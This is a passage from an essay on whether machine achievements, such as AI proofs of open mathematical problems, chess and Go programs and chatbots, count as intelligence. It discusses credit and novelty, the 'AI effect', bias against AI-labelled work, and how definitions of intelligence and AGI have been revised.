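This doubt does apply more strongly to language models, because they have learned from so much text and their makers rarely publish a list of it. Copying is the more likely explanation when a model's result matches an old paper, but the objection fails if no such paper exists. In August 2026, nobody knew a solution to any of Epoch's 68 problems, and the training data of the models Epoch tested ended by June. Mathematicians would almost certainly have noticed a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

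A machine's proof might also lack novelty if it drew on unpublished work. Rumours about where the Navier–Stokes proof came from circulated before OpenAI announced it, and Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, within hours of Alpöge's. His draft still has gaps. If he can fill them, he and Claude may have proved it independently, much as Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, and Claude's proof would be no less original for that.

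### Sharing out the credit

By his own account, Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach rather than just giving Claude the Riemann hypothesis and waiting. Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". On this account, neither would have finished alone, at least not in 2026. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, so he has a reason to be generous to it, but he also took less credit for himself by saying this.

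People also choose the problems. thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only obstacle to a result is that nobody has asked a model the right question. After OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open problems, users got two other models to repeat one of the results in an ordinary chat. The users had the advantage of already knowing that a machine could solve the problem.

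OpenAI had some help of this kind with Navier–Stokes. It began its effort after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a related problem. Believing that a problem is ready to be solved can help, even when the belief is false. In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late for a lecture and copied down two problems that he took for homework. They were famous open problems in statistics, and he solved them. Statisticians credit Dantzig with the proofs, although his professor had chosen the problems and mistaking them for homework had given him confidence.

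The people whose work a machine was trained on also have a claim to credit for its results. The European Mathematical Society (2026) noted that work on Navier–Stokes relied on decades of progress by mathematicians around the world, and said that mathematicians would need to settle questions of authorship and credit. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture also depended on earlier work, using methods Richard Hamilton had developed. Perelman turned down the Clay Institute's $1 million in 2010, saying that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. Most mathematicians nevertheless say that Perelman proved the conjecture, because he supplied what Hamilton's work lacked.

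A user can also tell a model the answer, or most of it, without meaning to. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If Claude's contribution came from those findings, it discovered very little, however new the result seemed to others, but it deserves credit for anything it added that the group had missed. Historians ask similar questions about James Watson and Francis Crick, who used Rosalind Franklin's X-ray results without her knowledge to work out the structure of DNA. They still worked out something Franklin had not, although she should have received more credit than she did.

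A machine meets the novelty requirement if it supplied a step that neither its user nor its sources had, even if other people deserve most of the credit for the discovery. Joint work is awkward to count, and in September Epoch AI changed its policy on problems that people and AI solve together, according to its *Open Problems*. The Erdős test avoids much of this difficulty because the models worked without human guidance on problems with no known solution. Astra's two solutions are better evidence of what a machine can do by itself than the more famous Riemann proof.

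Machines have achieved less in posing problems than in solving them. Erdős, Riemann and other mathematicians posed the best-known problems that AI systems solved in 2026. No AI system has produced an accepted theory of quantum gravity or invented a game to rival Go, the kinds of achievement Deutsch and Hassabis have in mind. Most doctoral students also get their problem from a supervisor, so requiring people to find their own would exclude many competent mathematicians. But asking a question that occupies a field for generations is a real achievement, and Riemann is famous for his hypothesis although he never proved it.

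## How standards have shifted as machines improved

People often stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as distinctively human, once machines have it. A sceptic who now asks whether a machine could pose a problem as deep as Riemann's might have asked in 1960 whether it could play decent chess. Writers on AI call this tendency the AI effect, usually as a complaint. But people may drop a standard because they dislike the result or because they have learned that it was a poor one, and it can be hard for an observer to tell which.

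### What the observer contributes

Turing described part of the effect in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, before machines had done much to cause it. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain or predict what it does, we are little tempted to call it intelligent. So one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not.

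Turing suggested a small experiment and had already tried a version of it. A poor chess player sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another, who is either a second poor player or a man choosing each move by following written rules. Turing thought the first player might find it quite difficult to tell which he was facing. The man following the rules would know how the moves were chosen, even though he sees the same game.

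Turing returned to this in 1950. He wrote that if you claim a machine can do something and then describe its method, you won't make much of an impression, because people think any mechanical method must be "really rather base". He was shrewd about how people react, but their reaction is no reason to deny that the machine is intelligent. A full explanation of how Emily Dickinson's brain worked wouldn't show that she lacked intelligence either.

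He also discussed the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He admitted that people seldom put it so openly. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument called for consolation rather than refutation, and suggested that this might be found in the transmigration of souls.

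Turing had no survey to support this, and he did not expect resistance to last. He predicted that by the end of the twentieth century the use of words would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He was about half right. People say that a chess program is thinking about its move, and Google calls one of its systems Deep Think, but anyone who seriously says that a chatbot thinks can still expect to be contradicted.

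### From draughts to chess and Go

Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the founders of AI for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), noticed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made a similar remark around 1970. Most people quote it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said his words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

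The popular version of the AI effect is about a field of research, and it can be true without anyone being unfair to machines. Once software could read printed addresses reliably, post offices bought it and AI researchers moved on to other problems. Researchers sometimes avoided the name "artificial intelligence" because it had a bad reputation with funders after earlier disappointments. Much of the usual evidence for the AI effect shows that people stopped calling a technology AI, not that they decided the task takes no intelligence. The label has since become fashionable again, and companies now put it on products that contain very little AI.

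Tesler's own version is about intelligence, and good evidence for it is harder to find. The critics McCorduck describes may have been different people each time. If one person says that chess requires thought, and someone else says after a computer wins that it doesn't, neither has changed their standard. The best evidence would be dated statements of both views from the same person.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularized Tesler's remark and predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He thought it might reply to an invitation to play by saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

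In February 1996 Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, although it lost the match. Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings.

His 1979 prediction was a causal claim, that nothing could play chess so well without general intelligence. Deep Blue played that well but couldn't talk about poetry or anything else, so the claim was false and he was right to give it up. His reversal looks like a textbook case of the AI effect, which he had helped to make famous, but he could make it without changing his idea of intelligence.

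Hofstadter later revised his opinion in the other direction. In 2022 he and David Bender published some of GPT-3's answers to absurd questions. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, the model answered October 2016. He took such answers to show that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he said in an interview that newer language models had shaken some of his most basic beliefs, and that he was afraid AI would soon leave humanity far behind.

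After computers won at chess, some people turned to Go as the test. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who played Go, told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at it. AlphaGo did so nineteen years later. The psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories tended to bring up what AI still couldn't do, and they began to study this reaction experimentally. People had reacted similarly to chimpanzees long before.

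### The toolmaking animal

Benjamin Franklin reportedly called man a toolmaking animal, and in 1949 the anthropologist Kenneth Oakley published the short book *Man the Tool-Maker*. This standard was practical for anthropologists because stone tools survive in the ground for millions of years, while speech and kindness leave no remains.

In 1960 the paleoanthropologist Louis Leakey sent Jane Goodall to observe chimpanzees at Gombe, in what is now Tanzania. She watched one push grass stems into a termite mound, pull them out and eat the termites that clung to them. The chimpanzees also made simple tools by stripping the leaves off twigs. When Goodall told Leakey, he answered, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans."

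Scientists did not accept chimpanzees as humans, and some made the standard for toolmaking stricter, for example by requiring that an animal use one tool to make another. In the early 1990s the archaeologist Nicholas Toth and his colleagues taught a bonobo called Kanzi to knock sharp flakes off one stone with another and cut a cord with them. Kanzi's flakes were cruder than the earliest ones known from human ancestors, so scientists could make the standard even stricter.

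People can also bend a definition to include something they want included, as Leakey did when he loosened the standard for the human genus, *Homo*. The anatomist Arthur Keith had proposed that a member of the genus must have a brain of at least 750 cubic centimetres. In 1964 Leakey, Phillip Tobias and John Napier lowered the minimum to 600 so that it would include fossils found near stone tools at Olduvai Gorge, which they named *Homo habilis*, or "handy man". Critics complained about this too.

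Leakey's choice has a close parallel in chess. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, people could say that it wasn't really playing, that chess doesn't take intelligence, or that Deep Blue was intelligent. Most people chose the second. The history of toolmaking suggests that people have long revised definitions this way, even without computers as rivals, but it doesn't show how often the revisions were justified. Toolmaking turned out to be a poor definition of humanity, but it still works well for the archaeologist's original purpose, because nobody attributes an excavated hand axe to a chimpanzee.

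### Ratings of human nature after news about AI

Santoro and Monin studied whether people change their idea of what it means to be human when they hear that machines are improving. They started with 20 human attributes, all listed in Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023).

| Shared with AI | Distinctive of humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
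| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the two lists, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each attribute. People rated humans higher on all 20, by a small margin on the shared attributes and a large one on the distinctive attributes. In the first experiment, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everybody then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had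 read about trees did.

The research, published in 2023, consists of five studies with 5,111 people. One of the later studies tested whether thinking about any humanlike thing would produce the same result, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Telling people that AI was advancing was enough to raise the ratings. Neither Simmons nor the researchers, in their summary, say how large the increase was, so the studies are better evidence that the effect exists than that it matters much.

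Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers would downgrade the abilities that machines share, but readers did not. People who had just read about AI rated logic and language just as essential to being human as people who had read about trees did. Logic fell only relative to attributes such as love and humour, which were rated higher. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin call their result the "AI effect", but in its older sense the phrase means that people stop counting an ability once machines have it, which the experiments did not find.

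The result can also be read harmlessly, as people naming what distinguishes humans from the AI they had just read about. Someone who had just read about pears would probably describe apples in the same way. The question was about being human, so people could reasonably give more weight to love without believing that it is part of intelligence. Neither having a body nor producing new ideas was on the list, so the studies provide little direct evidence about definitions that require them. The participants also read about AI before ChatGPT became popular, and Santoro and Monin ask whether regular users still feel threatened.

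*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) later found that contact with language models led people to rate their own minds more highly and made them less inclined to think that planning and feeling are unique to humans. The latter change is nearly the opposite of defending human uniqueness, but the two findings can both be true, since people can come to see an attribute as more essential to humans and less exclusive to them.

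*AI-induced dehumanization* found that when machines showed social and emotional skills, people credited them with something like a human mind, and then judged actual people, such as employees, to be less human than before. This didn't happen when the machines also had abilities that no human could have. People then contrasted machines with humans instead of seeing them as alike.

People can feel that machines threaten human distinctiveness and still accept them. In one experiment from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people watched a video in which a speaker argued either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard that robots could have minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness (an average rating of 5.06, compared with 4.08), but no greater threat to jobs or safety. Yet they were also more comfortable with robots staffing shops and restaurants,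 and more interested in having one as a companion. Better persuasion is unlikely to explain the difference, because the speaker who argued against robot minds seemed more convincing.

### The same work under two labels

Other psychologists have tested standards by changing only who is said to have made a work. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 people, who liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

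Experiments with music gave similar results. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, a review from 2026, describes two experiments, with 50 and 372 listeners, who heard the same music but read different accounts of its origin. Those who believed that AI had composed it enjoyed it less and found it less moving, and again the effect was stronger among those who thought creativity uniquely human. Listeners who believed the composer was AI also showed less activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body. The researchers interpreted this as a response to threat, but according to the review, it may not hold for other music and settings.

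Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans ran the largest set of experiments, sixteen in all, using creative writing. They found a persistent bias against work with an AI label. In the first experiment, 1,342 people each read one of six poems, all written by ChatGPT. The researchers told half of the readers that "a poet" had written theirs, and on average those readers rated the poems higher for quality, creativity and enjoyment than the others did.

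The results varied between experiments. In the second, the supposed human author was described only as "a participant in a prior study", and the AI label had no clear effect on ratings of quality or creativity, though people enjoyed the writing less. The description "a poet" may simply have impressed readers. In a later experiment with short stories, the AI label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens. Readers' beliefs about how much effort had gone into a story could statistically account for the whole reduction in that experiment.

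The penalty still appeared in *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), which asked nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Participants rated the slogans' quality lower when they thought an AI system had written them. They also trusted the author less to produce an effective slogan, and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own, a drop that came mainly from the Dutch participants. Participants overall found the task itself only slightly less meaningful.

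The same pattern appears in emotional conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI was better than people at creating a sense of closeness, but only if its partners thought it was human.

Some of this is probably prejudice, but who made a work can also affect its value. A letter from a friend means more than the same words from a greeting-card company because the friend chose them. Research on messages written with AI help supports this explanation. People who sent apologies or thank-you notes seemed less warm when AI had helped, but people who sent boasts or accusations seemed less cold. Readers apparently took AI help to mean that the words revealed less about the sender, good or bad. If they were simply hostile to AI, they should have judged the boasts more harshly too.

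This defence works better for letters and poems than for slogans. A slogan about drinking water has the same effect on a thirsty commuter whoever wrote it. Although a rater who is unsure how good a slogan is might reasonably use its source as a clue, the raters could read the slogans and judge them directly. These experiments therefore show that people apply different standards to the same work, at least some of the time. But they measure how much people like and admire a work, and someone can find a machine's poem disappointing while agreeing that it took intelligence to write.

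### When a test stops working

Researchers cared about chess programs partly because chess was a proxy for intelligence, which is harder to measure than skill at chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. If a machine can pass a test without having the ability the test stood for, it is sensible to drop the test.

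How strongly passing a test indicates an ability depends on how often things with the ability pass compared with things without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of strong general reasoners who take up chess become good at it, and that 5% of other people who take it up do. Learning that someone plays well then quadruples the odds that she is a strong reasoner. But if a chess program will play well whether or not it can reason about anything else, its success doesn't change the odds that it is a strong reasoner.

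So it can be consistent to admire Kasparov's mind and not Deep Blue's. The same victory is evidence of different things in a person and a machine, just as a teacher can judge a pupil's arithmetic from long division done in her head but not from long division done on a calculator. Even among people, chess skill was a weaker sign of intelligence than its reputation suggested. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between chess skill and the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

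People who wanted machines to be intelligent also discounted Deep Blue. McCarthy, who had given the field its name, was very unlikely to be protecting human pride when he complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. He wrote that this would have produced some science, but mainly very fast fruit flies.

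Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program found that KataGo often failed to notice when its opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones, and it beat KataGo in more than 97% of their games. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. A good human player would have seen the danger, so a program can evidently beat champions at Go without having everything that people use to play it.

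Calculation lost its prestige before machines could do it well. In the 1790s Gaspard de Prony organized the production of enormous mathematical tables for the French government. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of workers, many of them reportedly unemployed hairdressers, only added and subtracted. The historian Lorraine Daston argues that projects like this helped turn calculation from a sign of intelligence into mechanical drudgery. People learned the useful lesson that someone could produce correct tables without understanding them.

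This explanation justifies dropping a test only if the critic can say what the test stood for and give some reason to think that the machine lacks it. This was easy with Deep Blue, because chess was supposed to stand for broad ability and Deep Blue could only play chess. It is harder with a language model that writes legal letters, repairs software and proves theorems. A shortcut might explain any one of these abilities, and material in the training data might explain several, but the more unrelated things a model does, the less plausible it is that each is a separate trick.

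### Seeing too much in a machine

People also make the opposite mistake of crediting machines with abilities they lack. The classic example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published at MIT in 1966. It looked for certain words in what a person typed and rearranged the sentence into a reply, with no model of what the words meant. In its best-known form it imitated a psychotherapist. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask whether she had come because she was unhappy.

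Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so that she could talk to it alone. He was alarmed at how readily sensible people confided in the program. He had hoped that an explanation would stop this, and wrote in 1966 that once somebody explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, its "magic crumbles away". Turing had described the same process in 1948. Losing the sense of magic corrected a mistake in ELIZA's case, but it could also make people dismiss a machine that deserved more credit, so it is a poor guide to whether a machine is intelligent.

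Recent evidence supports the idea that knowledge of AI changes how people see it. Tully et al. (2025) found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it. They are more likely to find it magical when a system does a task that seems to need feelings or a personality, while people who know more recognize that the system can do the task without either. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated a Tesla in its Full Self-Driving mode as being as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, which seems hard to justify.

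ELIZA also shows how much expectations of machines have risen. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with five-minute conversations. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, which had no such instructions. Clumsy conversation used to be a sign of a machine, but in an earlier study by the same researchers, some interrogators thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and must be a person being difficult.

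### Declaring AGI reached

Definitions of AGI can also become looser, and some people who loosen them have something to gain. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI. He conceded that its model wasn't better than every human at every task, but said it was better than most humans at most tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That standard is more demanding, because a job usually consists of many tasks, and someone has to do them in the right order and notice when one goes wrong.

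The definition of AGI had legal consequences for OpenAI. Its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights to its technology, excluding AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore benefit from an easy standard and Microsoft from a hard one. In late 2024 *The Information* reported that the two companies had agreed to define AGI by whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since Windows has earned Microsoft far more. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI.

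A looser definition isn't always self-serving. People who used the term "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s mainly wanted to distinguish general systems from narrow ones such as Deep Blue, and by that contrast a chatbot that can discuss both chess and poetry is already fairly general. Others asked for more from the beginning. Mark Gubrud seems to have been the first to use the term, in 1997, the year Deep Blue won its match. Gubrud wanted systems that one could use in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. A model that still needs someone to check whether it has finished the job doesn't meet that standard.

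## Whether the definitions are made to exclude machines

People who think machines are intelligent say that critics invent requirements in the definition of intelligence to exclude machines. Critics answer that enthusiasts have lowered the standard so that machines meet it.

### The charge and the counter-charge

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. A machine must be good at tasks in many fields, but it doesn't have to work like a human brain, and it doesn't need perfection or mastery of every field, which no person has. They say that the demand for a body reflects a bias towards humans and "seems to be wielded only against AI", since people would accept a disembodied alien or a brain in a vat as intelligent. They also reject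 the demand for autonomy, because they think a system that spoke only when asked a question, like the oracle at Delphi, would still count as intelligent if its answers were accurate.

Erika Johnson, writing for the researchers' university, describes their three levels of evidence. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the middle, it performs like a gold medallist in academic olympiads and solves doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The researchers thought language models had reached the lower two by early 2026, and pointed out that few humans reach the highest.

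In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig asked why most commentators were reluctant to say that AGI had arrived. They thought that some people had a healthy distrust of the tests, and that others were committed to a rival theory of AI, wanted humans or living things to be special, or feared the economic consequences.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish two kinds of critic. Prescriptive critics say that a system must pass the test and also work in a particular way, for example by manipulating symbols. Empirical critics predict that a system built in any other way will fail the test. They reply that a system that passes refutes the prediction, and that anyone who thinks passing isn't enough should design a better test. This is a good answer to empirical critics, but it doesn't answer prescriptive critics who think that no test of behaviour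 could be enough.

*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis, called the essay claiming that AGI had arrived "an epic act of goal-post shifting". They said that AGI had always meant something more reliable than a chatbot. Models of the time often failed to multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. They added that being useful for many purposes doesn't make a technology intelligent, since the World Wide Web has many uses too.

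Models have since become much better at multiplication, but Marcus had also set a standard in advance. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that there would be no AGI by 2029. He listed five tasks and said he would concede if AI managed any three. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet, but because the list is public, others can easily notice if Marcus later raises the standard.

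Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus repeated the counter-charge in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that some people have replaced this with high scores on standard tests or the ability to do a large share of paid work. Both accusations can be true, because different people may have changed the definition in different directions.

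### Redefining a word

In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described what he called persuasive definitions. CNRS's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* recounts his example, in which two people discuss a friend who has little education and few literary references. One says the friend lacks culture, while the other points to his imagination, sensitivity and originality, and says he has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker keeps the positive connotation of "culture" but applies the word to different qualities.

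The word "intelligence" also both describes and praises, so people can redefine it in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence Does Not Do Human Things*, a popular essay, says that true intelligence has more to do with wisdom than with smartness, and that AI will never be wise because it has no body through which to experience life. The essay also calls people who think AI does more than calculate "simply not very clever", so its author apparently judges machines by their wisdom but opponents by their smartness.

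CNRS makes a good objection to Stevenson, who called only the new definition of culture persuasive. The person who said that the friend lacked culture was also using a definition, an older one that happened to exclude the friend. Likewise, someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do through a keyboard has chosen a definition that suits chatbots.

The philosopher Antony Flew described a related move. In a story quoted in Fallacy Files' *The No-True-Scotsman Fallacy*, a Scotsman reads about a shocking crime in Sidcup and says that no Scot would do such a thing. The next Sunday he reads about a worse one in Aberdeen and says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. The second report refuted his original claim, so he changed it to one that no evidence could refute. Someone who used to say that no machine could write a passable sonnet, and now says that a machine's sonnets aren't true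 poetry, may have done the same.

It is sometimes right to exclude a counterexample. If a child says that all fish breathe through gills and somebody mentions whales, the child should conclude that whales aren't fish, because zoologists have good reasons for separating the two that don't depend on the child's generalization.

Mathematicians have faced the same choice. Leonhard Euler noticed that for a solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame made from four bevelled pieces can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, called rejecting such a counterexample "monster-barring". People typically did this by saying that a frame was never a real polyhedron.

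Campbell, in *Grappling with Monsters*, notes that monster-barring saves the theorem but makes it cover fewer shapes. But the narrower class can be worth having. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) explains that the solids that obey Euler's formula turned out to be the ones that topologists regard as equivalent to a sphere. Roughly, you could inflate a rubber model of one into a ball, but not a rubber picture frame. Mathematicians who excluded the frame only to protect the formula had no good reason at the time, but others later found a good reason to exclude it.

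Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, who is not the Chen of the *Nature* article, turns to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap for a way to judge new definitions. Carnap thought there was little sense in asking whether a scientific definition of a vague everyday word is correct. He asked whether it is satisfactory, and he used four criteria:

- similarity to the way people already use the word
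- exactness
- fruitfulness, meaning how much it helps scientists to discover and state general truths
- simplicity

Joseph Chen's example of a bad definition defines intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This is exact and simple, but it has almost nothing to do with what anyone means by intelligence. Carnap's example of a good one was the zoologists' concept of a fish. It excluded whales, which an older usage had included, and the change was worthwhile because zoologists can say many more true things about fish in the narrower sense. A definition of intelligence that requires a living body also departs from ordinary use. It could be worth adopting if biologists found important general truths about living minds that hold for nothing else.

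### Four questions about a requirement

These ideas suggest four questions for anyone who says that intelligence requires something machines lack:

1. Is there a reason for the requirement that has nothing to do with machines?
2. Do its defenders apply it to people and animals in the same way?
3. Could any machine meet it?
4. Do its defenders keep it when a machine does meet it?

A reader on Leiter Reports suggests comparing a machine's performance with that of a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. This requirement does badly on the second question, because nobody thinks a person is less intelligent for using more energy. The comparison would be sensible for engines, and perhaps for computer designs.

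A requirement that no machine could meet isn't necessarily unfair. No machine can be a mammal, for example, but zoologists didn't define mammals in order to exclude machines. Still, defenders of a requirement that rules out every possible machine need a particularly good reason for it, because nothing a machine achieves could ever test it.

The table gives short answers for seven of the best-known requirements.

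| | Independent reason? | Applied evenly? | Could a machine meet it? | Kept when met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes's tests | Yes, reason works in every situation | Yes | Not in practice, he thought | He died long before any machine came close |
| Lovelace Test | Yes, delivering someone else's idea isn't originating one | No, it covers only artificial agents | Depends on what counts as explaining an output | Bringsjord added a condition |
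| Dreyfus's body and needs | Yes, an account of everyday skill | Yes | Yes, with a body and needs like ours | Not yet met |
| Brooks's sensing and acting | Yes, evolution and engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enactivists' living body | Yes, the biology of cells | Yes | Yes, if it maintained itself | Not yet met |
| Chollet's efficient learning | Yes, skill can come from practice alone | Mostly | Yes | He kept the definition and replaced the tests |
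| A discovery of Einstein's rank | Yes, what a human brain can do | Not to individuals | Yes | Not yet met |

Descartes offered his tests as a way to tell machines from people, but he also applied them to animals, and concluded that magpies and parrots have no reason although they can pronounce words. He didn't think reason required a voice, since he pointed out that people born deaf and mute invent signs to make themselves understood. He published the tests three centuries before anybody could build a machine with a serious chance of passing them. Chatbots now do well on his test of speech, and anyone who still accepts that test should count this in their favour.

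The Lovelace Test is the hardest of the seven to defend, because a person would fail it if scientists fully understood their brain. When neural networks seemed to meet its condition that a machine's designers cannot explain its output, Bringsjord added another condition. This looks like monster-barring, which means changing a definition to exclude a counterexample. In his defence, he also said what kind of machine-written novel would get his attention.

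Dreyfus took much of his account of skill from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who developed it before there were any computer programs to criticize. In 1965 he remarked on how badly computers played chess, and his opponents enjoyed it when he lost to a program called Mac Hack in 1967. He said that he had been describing existing programs, not predicting what later ones would do. In 1992 he argued that neural networks would need humanlike bodies and needs. His 1972 book already had chapters on both, so he wasn't inventing a new obstacle for neural networks. Joseph Chen avoids the objection by discussing only AI agents that can perceive and move, which is a fair response about bodies but doesn't address needs.

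Brooks wanted to build intelligent machines, so he had no reason to exclude them. If anything, he overestimated his robots. Abbate and Gaudenzi, in *Grounding Intelligence*, recall that in 1991 he placed them closer to insects than to bacteria and expected to reach the level of insects within two years. They think robots are still far from the simplest animals.

Roboticists still raise the issue. The title of Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) echoes Brooks's. The paper accepts that language models have passed the Turing test by many measures and can write a sonnet on demand, and asks whether this makes them intelligent. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player asked for a sonnet declines and says, "I never could write poetry."

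Enactivists accept that bacteria have a simple form of cognition, which most people find hard to believe. Someone who only wanted to exclude computers could have chosen a requirement with less awkward consequences. The founders of this approach also used computers in their own work. In 1974, Varela and Maturana, with Ricardo Uribe, published a computer model of a self-producing cell.

Chen and colleagues, quoted by a reader on Daily Nous, argue against Chollet's kind of requirement by saying that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master is just as good a player as someone who takes one. That is true, but most people would guess that the faster learner was cleverer, at least about chess, so people already apply Chollet's standard to each other. Chollet also wrote in 2024 that we'll know AGI is here when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for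 AI. New versions of his puzzles are attempts to find such tasks, so replacing an old version isn't by itself a change of standard.

The demand for an Einstein has become slightly easier to meet, because Hassabis moved the cut-off from about 1900 to 1911. Another demand for novelty has been partly met. In early 2026 a reader on Leiter Reports wrote that there was no reason to expect evidence that language models could produce "original proofs, or Eleanor Rigby". Within months, language models had produced original proofs. The reader could reasonably admit the mistake about proofs and still ask for a song as good as "Eleanor Rigby", but deciding that original proofs had never required anything special would be Flew's move.

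Dreyfus, Brooks and the enactivists all had reasons for requiring a body besides excluding AI, so Chen and colleagues are wrong if they mean that everyone with this requirement uses it only against AI. Their complaint is fairer about people who began to require a body only after a chatbot did something clever.

### Block's look-up table

Some people think a system is intelligent only if it works in the right way inside, whatever it does. The best argument for this is Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that looks up its replies. In the version he published in 1981, programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always gives sensible replies, and store them all in a machine. Each time you type a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply, without working anything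 out. Block said that it had the intelligence of a toaster, although its conversation would be as good as its programmers could make it.

On Daily Nous, Maudlin uses a lookup table as a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence. A big enough table could do any task that people do through a keyboard, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, only the people who filled it in were intelligent. The table would be too big to fit in the universe, but he thinks this doesn't matter because the example is about what intelligence means. He is right that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence.

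He then says that language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives generally good answers "need not be bigger than the visible universe". But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

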